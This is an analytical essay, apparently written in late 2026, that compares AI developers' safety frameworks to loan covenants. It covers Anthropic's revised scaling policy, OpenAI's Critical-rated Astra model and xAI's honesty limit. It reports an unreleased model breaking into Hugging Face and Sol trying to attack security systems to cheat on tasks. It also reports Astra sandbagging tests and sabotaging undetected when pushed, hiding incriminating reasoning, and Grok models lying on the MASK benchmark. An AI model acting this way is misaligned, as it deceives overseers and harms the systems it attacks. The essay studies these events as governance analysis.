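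Anthropic must have an outside reviewer examine a Risk Report only if the report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that readers can't judge its conclusions. The reviewer sees a nearly complete version and publishes comments, which Anthropic asks for within 30 days. Williams and Freund object that in all other cases Anthropic will be "grading its own homework".

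The other addition is a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public goals, which don't bind the company but have had some effect so far. One goal was to build an internal method for finding ways past the company's weapons classifiers that would find at least as much as all the outside researchers in its bug bounty program combined. Anthropic aimed to do this by January 1, 2027 and, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, succeeded on October 6, 2026. It had said it was only moderately confident of succeeding, so the goal was probably not easy, though Anthropic itself judged whether it had been met.

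### When version 3.0 still requires a delay

An appendix still requires Anthropic to delay development in two situations. In the first, Anthropic has or will soon have a model past the automated-research threshold, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In the second, there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, and Anthropic must delay until its own protections are at least as good. If just one competitor adopts a better protection that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay.

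Under the old policy, Anthropic began with strong protections and could lower them if rivals did less. Williams and Freund point out that the new policy reverses this starting point, so that Anthropic begins with weaker protections and raises them if rivals do more or if it has a clear lead.

The duty to delay resembles a springing covenant, which applies only after a borrower has drawn a certain share of its credit line. But the lender knows how much the borrower has drawn, whereas Anthropic would need evidence about its competitors' unreleased models, and it concedes that it often won't have enough. And while a springing covenant usually takes effect when lenders need it, Anthropic's duty lapses when the race is close and at least one rival is careless, which is when the pressure to cut corners is greatest.

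### Versions 3.1 to 3.4: redefining the thresholds

Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July 2026. Version 3.1 clarified that the company may pause even when the policy doesn't require it to. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) says the company "would strongly consider pausing" in other circumstances to make its models safer. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Version 3.4 requires Anthropic to disclose when it has redacted a Risk Report, but it also limits the full report to a group of at least 200 employees. Previously, all staff with regular clearance could read the full report.

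Anthropic also made important changes to the thresholds. In version 3.0, a model crossed the threshold for new weapons if it could significantly help a capable team. Since version 3.3, it must be able to replace scarce experts, of whom there may be only hundreds in the world. The new threshold looks harder to reach, although Anthropic says it matches the threat better. According to the investment platform Webull, Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report treats its models as able to give significant help with chemical and biological weapons but does not say that they can replace those experts.

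The automated-research threshold went through several definitions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) made clear that doubling the rate of progress means achieving two years' worth in one, which is different from making researchers twice as productive. Suppose that in a normal year computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient. Together they give

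3 × 3 = 9 times as much effective computing power.

Two such years in a row give

9 × 9 = 81 times as much,

so Anthropic would have to achieve roughly an 81-fold gain in one year.

Version 3.1 compared the pace of progress with what Anthropic would expect if AI made no significant contribution to the research. Version 3.4 also requires the pace to be double the fastest that Anthropic has observed without such help over at least three generations of models. Version 3.1 required only that the trend "could" lead to even greater acceleration, whereas version 3.4 requires that this seem "likely". The threshold would not be met if AI doubled the speed of research but a chip shortage kept overall progress level. Anthropic says it wants to identify the start of runaway self-improvement, which has been hard to define.

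Such details matter when the result is close, as borrowers know from the definition of EBITDA. Version 3.4 took effect on July 8. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR later reviewed the August Risk Report and calculated from its private figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by July 15, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

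Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely, no longer takes such thresholds literally. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, he expects a developer to change or find a way around a threshold if a model technically crosses it but seems harmless. He also expects the developer to treat an obviously dangerous model as having crossed the threshold, even if it technically hasn't. Under this fairly generous prediction, the decision depends on the developer's judgement, which the thresholds were supposed to constrain.

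| Version | Main thresholds | What a crossing requires | Who decides | Competitor clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | Help with weapons; self-replication | Next level of protections, or a pause | Board approves the tests in advance | May loosen limits in an "extreme emergency" |
| 2.0–2.2 (October 2024 to May 2025) | Help with weapons; automated AI research | Required safeguards, or a pause | Board approves changes to the policy, which the chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose | May lower safeguards if a rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent ones |
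| 3.0 (February 2026) | Known weapons; new weapons; sabotage by AI; automated research | Anthropic's own plan and a public report; no general duty to pause | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; also the board and Trust if the case relies on rivals' risks | Must delay if clearly ahead, or until it matches rivals that all have strong safety measures |
| 3.1–3.4 (April to July 2026) | The same four, with new definitions for new weapons and automated research | The same, but Anthropic may choose to pause | The same; the Trust also approves outside reviewers | The same |

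### Why Anthropic gave up the commitment

Anthropic's main reason for giving up the promise is that one company can't control the total risk from AI. If it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the field. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic concedes in version 3.0 that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise before it faced having to pause while competitors continued.

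Anthropic had also expected that crossing a threshold would be unmistakable and would persuade governments and rivals to act. In practice, the test results were ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial that it supported was also inconclusive, and by the time such a study ends, more powerful models are available. Meanwhile, the American government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Some protections that the higher levels might have required were also beyond any single company. RAND describes security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from the national security community.

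The last reason concerns incentives inside the company. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, recalls in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the original aim was to create "forcing functions". If a company's policy forbids it to train a powerful model without certain protections, its staff will hurry to build them. This worked for ASL-3, which pushed Anthropic to develop better classifiers. But if the protections are extremely expensive or impossible, staff can more easily avoid a pause by concluding that the model hasn't crossed the threshold. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic saw this incentive in its old policy and thought it could give a misleading picture of the risk.

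Some evidence supports this concern. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the AI R&D-4 threshold. It added that ruling this out was getting harder and required judgements "more subjective than we would like". Reaching the threshold would have required Anthropic to make an affirmative case that it had dealt with the risk of its models pursuing goals of their own. It published a report on sabotage risk anyway, as it had promised to do for new models of this kind. Two weeks later, version 3.0 abolished the threshold.

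This supports Karnofsky's view that the test had become a poor guide. It is also what one would expect if a company removed a test it was about to fail. Borrowers also renegotiate covenants before a breach, but their lenders have to agree and can ask for something in return. Anthropic offered Risk Reports and the roadmap in return, but it decided for itself what to offer.

### Was it a broken promise?

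In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz argues that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Williams and Freund partly agree. They think Anthropic gave the impression that its pause commitment was binding and failed to correct people who took it that way.

The footnote is a weak defense of Anthropic's change, because it allowed weaker safeguards only if a rival was already doing worse, while version 3.0 drops the general commitment regardless. The board's power to amend the policy is a better defense, since Anthropic had always said that the policy would change. But a promise that its maker can cancel at any time should not have reassured anyone very much. The critics' strongest objection is to how Anthropic described the policy, because readers of the opening summary would have expected the company to pause.

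Williams and Freund were initially rather negative about version 3.0 and became more positive after studying it. They compare three courses that Anthropic could have taken if it could not build the required protections:

1. It could have kept the commitment and paused, falling behind its rivals.
2. It could have kept the commitment and used the competitor clause to go ahead anyway, which would have tempted it to understate how much risk it was adding.
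3. It could drop the commitment, explain why, and publish more about its risks.

They prefer the third, because an honest weaker policy is better than a strong one that the company won't follow. They still have serious concerns. A pause would have been a credible signal that might have moved governments to act, and a report that admits high risk while justifying a release will not have the same effect. Other developers may copy the weaker commitments without the added openness. Anthropic could also have made more commitments within its own control, such as minimum spending on its safety goals or board approval for releasing its most capable models.

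Their conclusion depends on the assumption that Anthropic would not have paused, and they already thought a pause was unlikely before the rewrite. If the old promise had even a modest chance of holding, giving it up was a bigger loss than they acknowledge. Nobody can test this directly, but Anthropic's conduct in November 2026 is some evidence.

### The threshold Anthropic met in November 2026

In early November, Anthropic warned in the papers for its stock listing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for automated research. On November 9, it wrote that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day, it amended the listing papers to say that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", as Zinner reports. The two statements are compatible because the policy counts a doubling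 that Anthropic expects as well as one it has already observed. According to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), METR had estimated from internal data that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before.

Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to strengthen its safeguards or pause at this point. The new policy instead required it to pursue its own plan for the threshold and report on its progress. The duty to delay was very unlikely to have applied, since it requires either clear evidence of a lead or strong evidence that every relevant rival is safe. Zinner found no separate announcement on Anthropic's website, and the company said it was still "evaluating the implications".

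In February, when crossing the threshold would have brought an extra obligation, Anthropic found that its model fell short. In November, when crossing it brought no pause, Anthropic declared the threshold met based on a forecast. Karnofsky's argument about incentives predicts this, but the models had also improved a great deal in nine months, and a company selling shares has its own reasons to disclose such things. The evidence from loans offers less support for the argument, because borrowers were about as likely to narrowly pass a covenant test when their lenders were lenient as when they were strict. Milder consequences may not be enough to make people report honestly, although Anthropic went further and removed the most severe consequence altogether.

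### The delay to the next model

On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a model. He explained that Anthropic had decided to require stronger protection of the model's weights and better alignment than it had at the time. No safety or security incident had prompted the delay.

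No threshold required the decision either. Anthropic had recently met one, but the policy attached no delay to it, and Amodei presented the decision as voluntary. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company also paused the general release of new frontier models so that its safety measures could catch up.

The delay is evidence against the assumption that Anthropic would never slow down alone. A month earlier, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, had interpreted the company's listing papers to mean that it would slow down only if the whole industry did. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But a delay with a planned end is much easier to accept than a pause that lasts until a company has solved a hard problem. Amodei still considers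 stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

Anthropic resembles a borrower that repays part of its debt early. The payment makes the loan safer but doesn't entitle the lenders to another early payment. Anthropic chose the higher standard and will itself judge when it has met that standard. It could have started training in November without breaking its policy.

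Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, calls the essay a step in the right direction that does not go far enough. Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a research group, think that making the risk from AI very small would take many years of slower development. A six-week delay is a tiny part of that, and Anthropic may make up some of the lost time if its smaller-scale research continues during the delay. The delay may still be worthwhile if Anthropic uses it to make its weights harder to steal.

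Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. It describes the rule as an experiment and a first small step. Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the rule hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of Claude would separate the start of rapid self-improvement from extremely powerful AI, so the waiting periods would add up to 12 weeks.

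Amodei's larger proposal is legislation that would bind every developer and include speed limits on self-improvement. This answers one of Williams and Freund's criticisms, that a company which blames a collective action problem should campaign harder for regulation. Lifland and colleagues think American rules would not be enough, because the slowdown they have in mind would last many years, far longer than the American lead over China. They think an international agreement would probably be necessary, and they would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time to negotiate one.

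## OpenAI's Critical threshold and the Astra model

OpenAI still makes the kind of promise that Anthropic gave up. Its Preparedness Framework requires it to stop developing a model that reaches the Critical level of danger until it has specified adequate safeguards. In August 2026, OpenAI found that Astra, an upcoming model, might have reached that level in cybersecurity. It paused part of its work and added safeguards, then released Astra 27 days after the first warning. OpenAI had never rated a model Critical before, so Astra was the first real test of the promise.

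### What a Critical rating required in 2023 and 2025

OpenAI (2023) published the first version of the framework, a beta, on December 18, 2023. It covered cybersecurity, persuasion, autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological weapons. In each area OpenAI would rate a model low, medium, high or critical, first without safeguards and then with them. It could release the model only if the rating with safeguards was medium or below, and could develop it further only if that rating was high or below. A model rated critical without safeguards could therefore stay in development if safeguards lowered its rating to high or below. OpenAI promised to have those safeguards ready by the time a model reached the critical level. It said a pause might be necessary as a last resort.

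The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework dropped the risk rating for models with safeguards in place. OpenAI now tests what a model can do, describes the planned safeguards in a report, and asks its Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI said its old practice of repeating the same tests on the safeguarded model was flawed. The criticism is fair because these tests can't measure protections outside the model, such as banning a suspicious account.

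But the change also replaced a rating with a judgement. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's announcement of the update, promised stronger requirements. A critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, welcomes the clearer structure but objects that OpenAI generally doesn't state how confident it must be in its safeguards, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The equivalent in a loan contract would be a promise to keep debt sufficiently low, without stating a limit.

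OpenAI can end a halt under the 2025 text only after it specifies safeguards and security controls that would meet "a Critical standard", but it had not yet written that standard. Its detailed lists of safeguards cover only the High level, and it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical. Anthropic's first policy had a similar gap at ASL-4. The halt could also be short, since OpenAI only has to specify the safeguards to end it, although another rule requires them to be sufficient while development continues.

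The cybersecurity threshold became easier to reach. In 2023 a model was critical if it could find and exploit unknown flaws "across all software projects" without human help. Since 2025 it has only had to do so in "many hardened real-world critical systems". Under both versions, a model is also critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. A lender would call the 2025 change a tightening of the covenant, and it may have determined whether Astra reached the threshold.

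The rules on overruling the advisory group barely changed. In both versions, the chief executive or their delegate makes the final decision, with or without the group's participation, and the board can reverse it. But the 2023 version also provided for a monthly report to the board and a board say in who joined the group, and the 2025 version includes neither.

The 2025 version added a competitor clause, which lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done and conclude that lower safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. These conditions are stricter than those in Anthropic's old footnote, which applied even if a rival was only about to pass a threshold.

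OpenAI announced no such change in its August and September statements on Astra. Rivals can still affect its decisions less visibly. When the advisory group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it must consider the risk that other companies' released models already pose, and OpenAI doesn't have to announce how much weight the group gives that risk.

| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
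| Critical level in cybersecurity | Exploits unknown flaws in all software, or carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets | Exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems, or carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets |
| Condition for further development | Safeguards lower the rating to high | OpenAI has specified Critical-level safeguards, and they are sufficient during development |
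| Condition for release | Safeguards lower the rating to medium | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
| Who decides | Chief executive or a delegate; the board may reverse the decision | The same |
| Competitor clause | None | May lower safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones, subject to conditions |

In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. The Preparedness Framework remained the basis for managing the most serious risks.

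### From the first warning to the release

OpenAI had treated GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, as High in cybersecurity, and it did the same for GPT-5.6 Sol, the model before Astra. On the night of August 6, after several days of tests and expert assessments, it concluded it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

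OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet its new security rules, which included isolated test environments, limits on network access and stronger protection of the model's weights. It also promised to have government agencies and AI safety organisations test the model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. Slowing development is milder than halting it, but the framework requires a halt when a model has reached the Critical level, and OpenAI had found only that Astra might have. For a model that OpenAI expects to become Critical, the framework requires extra safeguards during development.

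OpenAI was also dealing with a separate incident that did not involve Astra. During testing, one of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that the company was not monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do.

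OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) describes a broader slowdown. The company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. (In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trying tasks and being rewarded for good results.) Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while it trained at a smaller scale and looked for more evidence that its models behaved as intended. Some work on Astra met the new security rules, but a significant number of projects were still waiting to move to safer systems. OpenAI also said it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework".

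OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28, after putting its new requirements in place. On September 1, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it rated Astra Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release. It was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

The rating rested on several kinds of evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently, and Astra again did much better than Sol. It also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it broke through the defences of a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

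OpenAI released Astra on September 3 to a limited set of organisations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* said that paying ChatGPT users and outside developers would get it over the following days. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the standard version refuses advanced cybersecurity tasks, including writing code to prove that a flaw can be exploited. At first only a small group of testers could use Astra for such work. OpenAI planned to extend access through Daybreak Blue, its program for people who defend computer systems.

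### The safeguards and their cost

The most expensive new protection was probably the monitoring. Detectors examine the model's internal activity each time it produces a token, or piece of text. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which check the model's actions and reasoning for signs of theft, sabotage or unauthorised access. The system pages OpenAI's staff about the most serious alerts, and they are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

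OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used for the inference (running a model to produce output) that it covers. Constantin calls this "a fifth of the machine", but the share of OpenAI's total computing power must be smaller, because the estimate leaves out unmonitored inference and all other computing. The added computing power also varies a good deal between tasks.

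OpenAI trained Astra to be harder to misuse as well. On a set of prompts designed to get forbidden help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for Sol. That still leaves 8.5%. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried eight times would have about an even chance of getting through:

1 − 0.915⁸ ≈ 0.51.

This is only an illustration, because real attempts are not independent and the released product also has classifiers that block requests and staff who ban accounts. It still shows why OpenAI could not rely on refusals alone.

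OpenAI also needed evidence that Astra would not attack anything on its own initiative. It gave Astra and Sol very hard or impossible hacking tasks in which they could cheat by attacking nearby security systems. Sol, without its production safeguards, tried this in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. Six days after the release, OpenAI amended its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to explain how this test related to Astra's training and to warn that a lack of observed failures does not make a model reliable everywhere.

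Monitoring may also work less well on Astra than on earlier models. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra has more control over its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, and is less likely to reveal incriminating information there. When testers pushed it to evade the monitors, it could underperform on tests undetected and sometimes commit sabotage undetected too. OpenAI stresses that Astra was following instructions in these tests and that it violates safety restrictions less often than Sol. A lender would still worry if a borrower's accounts became harder to read just as the borrower passed its limit.

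### The case that the tripwire worked

OpenAI's conduct in August fits the purpose of a tripwire fairly well. It set the threshold more than a year in advance, tested the model, and announced the result within a day. It then stopped work that didn't meet a higher standard and released the model with more protection than any of its predecessors.

The threshold clearly caused some of this. OpenAI already required monitoring whenever a model as capable as Sol used tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. After August 7, it extended the requirement to all of Astra's tool use. It also applied its strictest security rules to Astra because the model might be Critical. The system card attributes the safeguards on internal use to the framework. By then, OpenAI's staff could cite an obligation when a project had to wait.

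OpenAI also gave itself the more demanding rating when the evidence was arguable. The outside tester Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and OpenAI could have cited that to avoid a Critical rating. Borrowers near a covenant limit tend to use such leeway to pass, as the unusual number of narrow passes suggests. OpenAI may have had a commercial reason to accept the rating, since it shows security companies how capable the model is. On November 5 it launched GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra for finding software flaws (Riley, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*, 2026). But a company that only wanted publicity could have gotten it without delaying its largest training run.

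The threshold was less responsible for the two-week pause, the part of the episode that most resembles the promised halt. In September OpenAI said it had paused this training after the Hugging Face incident to strengthen the systems in which it trains its models. It had held the larger runs for longer while it set higher safety and security standards. In the August statement, OpenAI had cited both the incident and the Astra results as reasons for slowing down. Without the incident, the finding about Astra might have led to tighter security and a later release but no general pause in training.

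Part of OpenAI's response came only after a model had caused harm. This weakens the comparison with a maintenance covenant, which gives an early warning.

### A waiver without a lender

The less favourable reading is that OpenAI judged its own compliance and then began to rewrite the rule. It designed most of the tests and decided what the results meant. It also had to decide what counted as a Critical standard of protection, because the framework didn't define one. Its advisory group then advised that the safeguards were sufficient, and its leadership agreed. On this reading, OpenAI acted like a borrower that fails a covenant test, writes the conditions for its own waiver and certifies that it has met them.

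OpenAI restarted its largest run on August 28, rated Astra Critical on September 1 and declared the safeguards sufficient in the same announcement. It therefore never had a model that was officially both Critical and without adequate safeguards, the situation in which the duty to halt is strongest. This could reflect good planning, since OpenAI acted while the rating was still uncertain. But the same sequence could also let a company delay a rating until it no longer has any consequences. The August warning makes such a delay less likely in this case, but nothing in the framework would prevent it.

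OpenAI made larger concessions to go ahead than many borrowers make for a waiver. It delayed a major product, gave up computing power and accepted that its safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, whereas Enservco's bank charged the company only $20,000. Judged only by how much it gave up, OpenAI compares well with a typical borrower.

But OpenAI set its own terms, whereas lenders set the terms for a borrower, and the people who would suffer from a cyberattack had no part in the decision. A lender can refuse a waiver, ask for more in return, or attach conditions that remain in force after the borrower has recovered. OpenAI invited government agencies and safety organisations to test Astra, but its own leadership decided to release it. OpenAI can relax the monitoring next year if the cost becomes inconvenient, unless a law or a contract prevents it.

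A second party might still be lenient. Bird and colleagues estimate that lenders overlooked most breaches. An outside body with power over AI releases might also give in to a popular company during a boom, but it would have less to gain from a release than OpenAI would.

The Astra episode is good evidence that a threshold can lead a developer to notice a danger and build protections sooner than it otherwise would. It is weak evidence that OpenAI would accept a long halt, because OpenAI judged that it had built sufficient protections in less than a month. As Karnofsky argued about Anthropic's policy, such a commitment is much harder to keep when staff may need a year to build the safeguards or may not succeed at all. A Critical rating in AI self-improvement might be such a case, because OpenAI would have to show that it could still control a rapidly improving system. Astra did not reach even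 OpenAI's indicative threshold for High on a test of debugging research experiments.

### The dispute over the preparedness team

How far OpenAI's own tests can be trusted depends partly on who runs them. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models and designed ways to contain them, at the end of July, about a week before the Astra warning. According to Constantin's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), OpenAI divided the team's work among senior staff in existing teams and described the change as streamlining before a stock market listing. Nobody appears to have lost a job.

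OpenAI disputes the report. A spokesperson told Constantin's outlet, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." On August 18, the outlet added the denial to its article and admitted that it should have asked for comment first. OpenAI says the leaders of its research on cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its story at the time of the update.

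The two accounts agree that senior staff now have responsibility for separate risks, but disagree about whether a preparedness team still exists. Constantin worries that no single team now sees all the risks together. The 2023 framework required one team to run the tests, forecast new risks and report every month to the advisory group, the leadership and the board. The 2025 version doesn't mention such a team, so OpenAI could close it without breaking any promise. Yet OpenAI identified Astra's abilities soon after the reported change, which suggests that at least its cybersecurity testing still worked.

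### The unfinished rewrite

OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. Instead, it applied the 2025 version to Astra while saying it needed a broader one. In August it promised to "evolve" the framework to cover training as well as release, and to reflect what future models can do.

OpenAI gave some idea of the new approach on September 28. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it argued that a company should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on its most advanced models. Ideally these would be safety cases, detailed arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. Other industries where failures can kill people, such as aviation and nuclear power, already use them. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said it was working on a framework to turn its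 practices into rules.

On November 18 OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, an overview of how it contains models during research, tests and monitors them in internal use, and protects against misuse after release. But it appears not to have published a new version of the Preparedness Framework by early December 2026, so the April 2025 text, with its duty to halt, presumably still applies.

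The rewrite will not necessarily loosen the rules. OpenAI tightened its practices in August and September, and a requirement to justify each major training run in advance would cover more than the present framework, which mostly concerns release. The risk is that a safety case depends even more on the company's judgement than a threshold does. Anthropic made a similar change in version 2.0 of its policy, sixteen months before it dropped its general commitment to pause. If OpenAI's next version requires safety cases and keeps the halt, the Astra episode will have strengthened the framework, but if it drops the halt, OpenAI will have removed it after the first model to reach the Critical level.

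## Three disputes over whether a safety test applied

OpenAI accepted that its strictest rule might cover Astra, and acted on it. In three other cases, involving xAI, OpenAI and Google, the developer kept a test in its framework but either denied that the test required anything of a particular model or treated a failed result as harmless. Gallagher describes all three in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety promises.

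### xAI's limit on lying

xAI, which makes the Grok models, promised at an international summit in Seoul in 2024 to publish a safety framework and follow it. Its first draft, in February 2025, consisted largely of placeholders. A fuller version followed on August 20, six months after the deadline that xAI had set itself, according to Gallagher. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) allows the company to release a system only if it has "a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK".

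MASK is a set of about 1,000 questions that test whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure. A question might ask the model to write a company statement denying something that the model knows to be true. The tester records the answer, asks the model in a neutral setting what it believes, and compares the two. The result is

dishonesty rate = questions on which the model contradicts a consistent belief ÷ all questions.

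The honesty score is one minus this rate, so a model counts as honest if it refuses to answer or has no consistent belief to contradict.

Six days after xAI published the limit, its *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reported a dishonesty rate of 71.9% for a new model, almost 22 percentage points over the limit. The model was already in use, because xAI had quietly released it under the codename "sonic" the week before announcing it.

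Gallagher summarises xAI's defence as a claim that the limit did not apply to a coding model. xAI put it slightly differently in the card. Without mentioning the limit, it wrote that the result did "not currently pose serious concerns" because the model was for coding and few people would use it as a general assistant. It also suggested that the cause was its safety training, which had taught the model to answer any request without a clear criminal purpose, possibly including requests to lie.

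Critics had two good replies. *A benchmark for measuring honesty* would be of little use if each product could opt out, and *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* points out that xAI's rule made no exception for a model's abilities or use. Gallagher adds that the danger of losing control may be greater with a coding agent, which takes actions, than with a chatbot. xAI had put the limit in the loss-of-control part of its framework, so the number of people chatting with the model was not obviously relevant. xAI had also written in the same card that it ran the test because customers could use the model for general chat.

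xAI did have a possible defence in the last section of its framework, which allows that the benefits of "a particular modality and/or type of release" may outweigh the risks that a benchmark identifies. But it did not cite this clause in the card or explain what the benefits were.

### The later Grok results

Like the coding model, Grok 4 Fast exceeded the limit. xAI released it in September 2025 with two settings, one that reasons before answering and a faster one that doesn't. According to xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), its dishonesty rate was 47% with reasoning and 63% without. Adding an instruction to be truthful lowered the rates to 21% and 54%, so the faster setting still failed. xAI had promised in its framework to instruct its models not to deceive users, yet it admitted that the standard instructions for Grok 4 Fast left this out and that developers would have to add it.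 Gallagher does not mention this model, although its result is harder to excuse than the coding model's because xAI offered it for general use.

Grok 4.1, released in November, passed. Gallagher gives the reasoning version an "honesty rate" of 49%, which would mean it lied on 51% of questions and failed. But xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) labels the 49% as a dishonesty rate and gives 46% for the version that answers directly, so both versions are within the limit.

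The pass was very narrow. If the 1,000 questions are a random sample of the situations in which a model might lie, the standard error of the result is

√(0.49 × 0.51 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 1.6 percentage points.

A result one point below the limit is therefore weak evidence that the model's true rate is below 50%. Borrowers also tend to pass covenant tests by small margins, but one close result doesn't show that xAI aimed for it.

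| Model | Date of card | Dishonesty rate | Version of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Code Fast 1 | August 2025 | 71.9% | MASK |
| Grok 4 Fast, with reasoning | September 2025 | 47% | MASK |
| Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning | September 2025 | 63% | MASK |
| Grok 4.1, with reasoning | November 2025 | 49% | MASK |
| Grok 4.1, without reasoning | November 2025 | 46% | MASK |
| Grok 4.20, single agent | April 2026 | 27% | Modified MASK |
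| Grok 4.20, multiple agents | April 2026 | Not reported | — |
| Grok 4.6 | August 2026 | 1.9% | MASK-Rectified |

xAI kept the limit when it rewrote its policy to comply with California's Senate Bill 53. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), dated December 30, repeats the rule word for word. California could therefore now in principle penalise a breach.

The next model, Grok 4.20, raised a new problem of scope because it can work as a single agent or as several agents that share a task. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reported 27% for the single agent and no result for the group. xAI explained that the test's instructions would interfere with those it gives each agent. That may well be true, but the framework had no exception for such a difficulty, and outsiders could not tell whether the multi-agent version met the limit.

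xAI then removed the number. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), in force since June 30, does not mention MASK. The company must instead find the risks from a model "acceptable", with a margin of safety, in an "overall judgment" of all the evidence. In some ways the new rule is broader. It applies to development as well as release, and it covers the use of AI to manipulate people on a large scale. xAI was also not about to fail the old test, since Grok 4.20's single agent had passed it easily.

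xAI still runs a version of the test. For MASK-Rectified, it changed the grading so that a model no longer counts as lying when it is obviously playing a role. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) gives a rate of 1.9%, compared with 0.67% for Grok 4.5. The change is reasonable, because an actor reading a script isn't lying. It also makes the fall from 27% impossible to interpret, since xAI has not published results for one model under both gradings. Some of the improvement may be real, but some of the answers that used to count as lies now don't.

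### OpenAI and the meaning of a High rating

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as High in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*, this was a precaution, because the company had no definitive evidence that the model reached the threshold.

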